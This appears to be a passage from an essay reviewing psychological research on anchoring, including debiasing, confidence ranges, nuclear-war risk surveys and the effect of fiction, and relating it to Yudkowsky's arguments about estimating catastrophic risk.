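The failure of payment and warnings to reduce anchoring once seemed to support selective accessibility, as did a result from Jacowitz and Kahneman. About 15 per cent of unanchored estimates lay beyond each of their anchors, but when other people were asked whether the true value was above or below an anchor, a much larger share placed it beyond the anchor. So the anchor had affected them before they gave an estimate they could have adjusted.

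Several later experiments have failed to support selective accessibility. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran four experiments using an earlier test of whether an anchor brings matching facts to mind, and a fifth using another method. None produced evidence for the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Štěpán Bahník asked people to name an example of the kind of thing they had just compared with an anchor, and found that the anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. However, Bahník and Strack (2016) found some support for the theory in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They predicted that a comparison should add nothing if the question itself already brings the same facts to mind, and found weaker anchoring in such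 cases.

Neither theory fits all the results. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* favours adjustment over selective accessibility, partly because load mattered. Röseler and colleagues reject the current adjustment theory because time didn't matter, but they think a revised version is the most promising approach. In their version, people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it, so extra time needn't take them further from it. Simmons and colleagues similarly describe people who worry that they have adjusted too far.

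### Considering the opposite

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found that debiasing reduced anchoring. This doesn't necessarily contradict the failed tests of forewarning, because debiasing can mean any attempt to counter a bias, and some attempts give people more to do than a warning does. For example, people who are told to consider the opposite have to list reasons why the anchor is wrong.

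Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace, asked whether a dent was worth repairing, and mentioned that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The expert said whether this was too high or too low and then valued the car. Before the valuation, half the experts were also told that a friend had disagreed with the price, and were asked to give reasons against the price.

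| | Low anchor (2,800) | High anchor (5,000) | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Arguments against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Listing arguments cut the difference by two thirds. The experts had the car in front of them, so the first row also supports Yudkowsky's view that anchoring occurs outside the laboratory. However, an owner's asking price is not an irrelevant number, and each group had only fifteen experts. The friend's disagreement may also have shifted some valuations by itself, since it gave the experts a second opinion that contradicted the anchor.

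The second experiment used anchors of 20 and 80 per cent, which the researchers described as random. They asked 31 students how likely two political events were. Some students listed three arguments for each event, some listed three against, and others listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, but did not significantly change the gap between high and low anchors. The averages below are in standard deviations from the overall average:

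| | No arguments | Arguments for a high estimate | Arguments for a low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High anchor | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| Low anchor | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

Students who argued against a high anchor averaged −0.26, while those who argued against a low one averaged 0.12. This reverses the usual order and suggests that arguing against an anchor can overcorrect for it. With so few students, the reversal could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the arguments influence the estimate separately from the anchor and do not exactly cancel its effect.

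In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, Chapman and Johnson had also found that people anchored less when prompted to think of features that did not fit the anchor. Prompting them to think of features that did fit made no difference, presumably because they were already doing so. The students in the German experiment, by contrast, seemed to respond to arguments on either side. Both sets of results indicate that considering reasons against an anchor helps to correct an estimate.

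Mussweiler and colleagues argue that listing reasons against a number demands less of people than correcting their estimate by a chosen amount. They need to be motivated and to suspect that the number has influenced them, but they don't have to judge by how much. If the suspicion is mistaken, however, listing reasons against the number can distort an estimate that was accurate.

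## From laboratory numbers to estimates of catastrophe

Few of the experiments described so far involved questions about anything dangerous. Yudkowsky applies their results to catastrophic risk when he discusses expert confidence bounds and fiction. Surveys in which people estimated the chance of nuclear war provide a more direct test.

### Best guesses and confidence bounds

The imaginary expert on Substance P was 99 per cent sure that the true threshold was above 500 terawatts. Yudkowsky considers this bound too close to the best guess of 4,000 terawatts.

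Such an error can hide a serious risk. Suppose the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling count as equal steps. A 1 per cent chance that the threshold is below 500 terawatts then implies a chance of about 1 in 100 billion that it is below 10, which fits the expert's answer of "impossible". But people's bounds fail far more often than they expect. Yudkowsky cites work by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which people set 98 per cent ranges for a total of 1,000 quantities, and 426 of the true values fell outside. If the expert's bounds fail that often, with half the misses on each side, the chance of a threshold below 500 is about 21 per cent, and the chance of one below 10 is about 1 in 90.

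Experts make this mistake too. In another study that Yudkowsky cites, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven did. This shows that the ranges were too narrow, but not that starting from a best guess made them so. To test that, researchers have to compare the ranges of people who make a best guess first with those of people who don't.

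Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, made this comparison with mostly student participants, who set ranges for unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. Some wrote down a best guess first, some only kept one in mind, and others went straight to the range. Another group saw a guess that someone else had written. If a best guess holds the bounds close to it, writing one down should make people more overconfident, or make no difference if they silently make a guess anyway. Instead, it made them less overconfident. The table gives the percentage of 90 per cent ranges that contained the true value:

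| | Experiment 5 | Experiment 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No guess requested | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Own guess, kept in mind | 35.0 | – |
| Own guess, written down | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Someone else's guess | – | 30.8 |

Other groups in the sixth experiment also rated their ability to estimate each quantity before giving the range. Writing down a guess made a smaller difference in these groups, 39.6 per cent against 34.4. Those who had written a guess rated their ability at 3.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who had made no guess and 5.1 for those who had seen someone else's. This fits Block and Harper's suggestion that people realise how little they know when they have to commit to a number.

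Someone else's guess acted as an anchor, because people who saw it centred their ranges closer to it. The correlation between the guess and the middle of the range was 0.53, compared with roughly zero for guesses people had not seen. It is less clear whether seeing a guess also narrowed the ranges, since it did in the fourth experiment but not in the sixth.

These results undermine Yudkowsky's objection to asking for a best guess first, but they don't refute the theory behind it. People who kept a guess in mind performed almost exactly like people who weren't told to guess, which is what we would expect if everyone starts from a silent guess. In that case, insufficient adjustment could still be narrowing everyone's ranges, and writing the guess down could be helping for a separate reason.

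But something besides anchoring is probably involved. In Block and Harper's earlier experiments, people who made no guess set 50 per cent ranges for unfamiliar quantities, and about 35 per cent of these ranges contained the truth. The 90 per cent ranges contained it no more often, although they should have been much wider. People seem to give similar ranges whatever level of confidence they are asked for.

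A warning against overconfidence also helped, raising the share of 50 per cent ranges that contained the true value from 29 to 38 per cent for unfamiliar quantities. Warnings about anchors have worked much less well, perhaps because they leave people unsure how far to move their estimates, whereas people told that their ranges are too narrow at least know to widen them.

The evidence on how making a best guess first affects people's ranges is mixed. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, by Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, contrasts Block and Harper's result with a 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg, in which ranges became narrower after an initial estimate. It raises the possibility that experts and novices respond differently. If so, Yudkowsky could still be right about the Substance P expert, who has thirty years' experience, even though he is wrong about students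 guessing the size of Singapore.

The form of the request may matter more than whether a best guess comes first. According to *The Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy* (2020), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman showed in 2004 that people are more overconfident when they give a single 80 per cent range than when they give two separate bounds, each with 90 per cent confidence. They suggested that setting each bound separately makes people draw on more evidence, much as considering the opposite does. In Yudkowsky's story, the questioner asks for a 98 per cent interval, but the expert replies with two 99 per cent bounds, which this evidence suggests is the better method.

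*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes another promising result. Researchers asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, without specifying a confidence level, and then asked how confident they were in the range. Ranges with a stated confidence of 80 per cent contained the truth 68.1 per cent of the time, which was considerably better than in previous studies. The experts still gave a best guess, so getting good ranges doesn't require leaving out that question.

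Numbers that come from someone else may be a greater danger. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people online about past hotel prices in Rome. Most first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor of either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others described how they thought prices were spread. A control group described the spread without seeing an anchor.

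The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large when people gave a single average as when they described a full distribution. But both anchors made the distributions narrower than in the control group, and their shape leaned towards the anchor. So asking for a full distribution may weaken an anchor's effect on the average, while the anchor still makes people surer of their answers. Some of this extra confidence may be reasonable, since the anchors were believable hotel prices and people could have taken them as hints.

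### The chance of nuclear war

Between January 1985 and May 1987, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He describes the results in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*. One group first said whether the chance was greater or less than 1 per cent. A second group answered the same question about 90 per cent, or 99 per cent in one version of the survey, and a third saw no anchor. All three groups then estimated the chance.

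In every version, the low anchor produced lower estimates than no anchor, and the high anchor produced higher ones. Plous calls the effect strong but reports only its direction in this account. The effect did not differ significantly between surveys that asked about the chance that war would happen and those that asked about the chance that it would not. It also did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about nuclear war.

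This is much better evidence about catastrophic risk than the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because the participants were estimating a real danger that many of them had already thought about. Familiarity made no difference, which seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' first study, in which students who considered themselves knowledgeable resisted the anchor. But someone can know a lot about missiles and treaties without having much basis for choosing between 5 and 30 per cent.

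The surveys do not show that irrelevant numbers affect estimates of catastrophe. Plous's anchors concerned the same event as the answer and were on the same scale, and respondents had to compare the two. These are ideal conditions for anchoring. Respondents also had no reason to think the figures were random. Someone asked whether the risk is above 1 per cent may infer that somebody thinks 1 per cent is about right.

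Experienced professionals are also influenced by numbers that look informative. Plous describes a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in which estate agents toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, and estimated its value. The house had an official appraisal of $135,000, which the agents did not see. They valued it at $114,204 on average when the listed price was $119,900, and at $128,754 when the listed price was $149,900. The two averages give an anchoring index of 0.49. Only one agent in ten mentioned the listed price among their three main considerations. Similarly, an expert who reads other people's estimates of extinction risk before making one may find it hard to tell how much those estimates influenced their own.

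Plous also warns that a number used in an argument can undermine it. In 1986, a newspaper columnist argued that even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of Soviet nuclear weapons might not be good enough. Readers may have concluded that such defences were about 99 per cent effective. Plous infers this from the survey results and did not test it, but the figure did at least concern the quantity that readers would be judging.

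### The form of the answer

Estimates of extinction risk can also depend on the answer format, even when the question contains no anchor. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1 per cent" because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022, has found enormous differences of this kind in surveys of the public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was a few per cent when people answered in percentages, but below one in a million when they answered in odds after seeing the probabilities of some rare events.

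The examples may have worked as anchors, since they showed people very small numbers before they gave their estimates. But they may also have taught people what a small probability looks like, and odds make such probabilities easier to write down. A person who moves from 1 per cent to one in a million for these reasons may be expressing the same belief more accurately. Because the examples and the response format changed together, the comparison can't separate these explanations. A cleaner test would vary only the examples and keep the format fixed, as Plous varied the anchor and kept the question fixed.

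The difference is large enough that a single median from a public survey is a poor guide to what people believe about extinction. Anchoring is only one possible cause of this measurement problem.

### Films and stories

Yudkowsky expects a film to shift estimates more than a briefly seen number does, partly because our ancestors had no moving pictures, so anything they saw with their own eyes was real. His main example is reporters who cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, when writing about artificial intelligence. He argues that they recall the films' events as if they had happened once and might happen again, even though they do not treat the script as a prophecy.

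He describes this generalization from fictional evidence as a mixture of anchoring and availability. Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The comparison with anchoring is weak. *Terminator* does not give a probability that machines will destroy humanity, so viewers have no figure from which to adjust, and a longer exposure does not make up for that. Even numbers often have little effect when they are on a different scale or merely in view. A film may influence people more than a wheel of fortune does in other ways, but experiments with the wheel can't show that.

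Plous reports a form of anchoring without numbers. George Quattrone and colleagues changed people's opinions of SALT II, an arms control treaty, by giving them either a positive or a negative essay about it. But essays contain reasons, and readers may have found them persuasive, which is different from being influenced by something they know to be irrelevant.

Availability has better support, some of which Yudkowsky gives elsewhere in the chapter. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. A follow-up study found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between these errors and selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers. This makes it plausible that vivid coverage distorts people's sense of risk, but a correlation can't prove that the coverage caused the errors. Newspapers also report real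 deaths, so readers have some reason to learn from them.

Yudkowsky also describes an experiment at a forecasting congress, which Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983. One group of professional analysts judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Describing how the crisis might happen made it seem more probable. This resembles the effect of a film more than any random-number experiment does, though the analysts were considering a serious scenario, not one they knew to be invented.

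Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested learning from fiction in *Learning Errors From Fiction* (2006). Students read short stories that contained some false statements about the world, and later took a general knowledge test, where they used errors from the stories as answers. Warning them that the stories might contain errors did not reduce this effect. Making the stories easier to read did not reduce it either, although it should have left readers with more attention for checking facts. Asking students to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

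These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that knowing a story is fiction does not fully protect people from its influence. They also fit the finding that people correct for an anchor better when they have to list reasons against it than when they only read a warning. But the stories contained specific false answers to the test questions, whereas *Terminator* doesn't give a probability of extinction. And someone who picks up a wrong fact about geography from a story won't necessarily raise their estimate of a risk after watching a film about it.

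In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. The viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events, perhaps because the film's exaggerated science made real warnings seem far-fetched. Anchoring would have moved their estimates towards the film, so it can predict the effect of fiction poorly. One film can't establish a general rule, and its effects may have been brief, but the result shows that concern and estimated probability can move in opposite directions.

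Yudkowsky suggests that films could make people less worried about extinction, because the world is usually saved in the end. If fiction can push estimates either way, we can't tell whether someone's estimate is too high or too low just from knowing that they have seen *Terminator*.

His advice about fiction does not depend on the answers to these questions, or even on whether films act as anchors at all. Writers choose events that make a good story, so an event's appearance in a film is no evidence that it is likely. The details that make a story convincing also make it less probable. If a scenario needs five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, it has only a 33 per cent chance of happening.

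The same is true of his complaint that people discussing existential risk often take their "categories, choices, consequences, and strategies" from films, books and television. A group that discusses only whether robots will rebel may never consider dangers that are too undramatic for a film. That omission would be a mistake even if everyone in the group accurately estimated the probability of a robot rebellion. A film can still suggest a possibility worth investigating, as long as the investigation relies on other evidence.

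Resembling a film also doesn't make a danger less likely. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who calls a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive. The criticism might be fair to the novel, but the critic would have to study astronomy and the historical record to estimate the chance of a strike.
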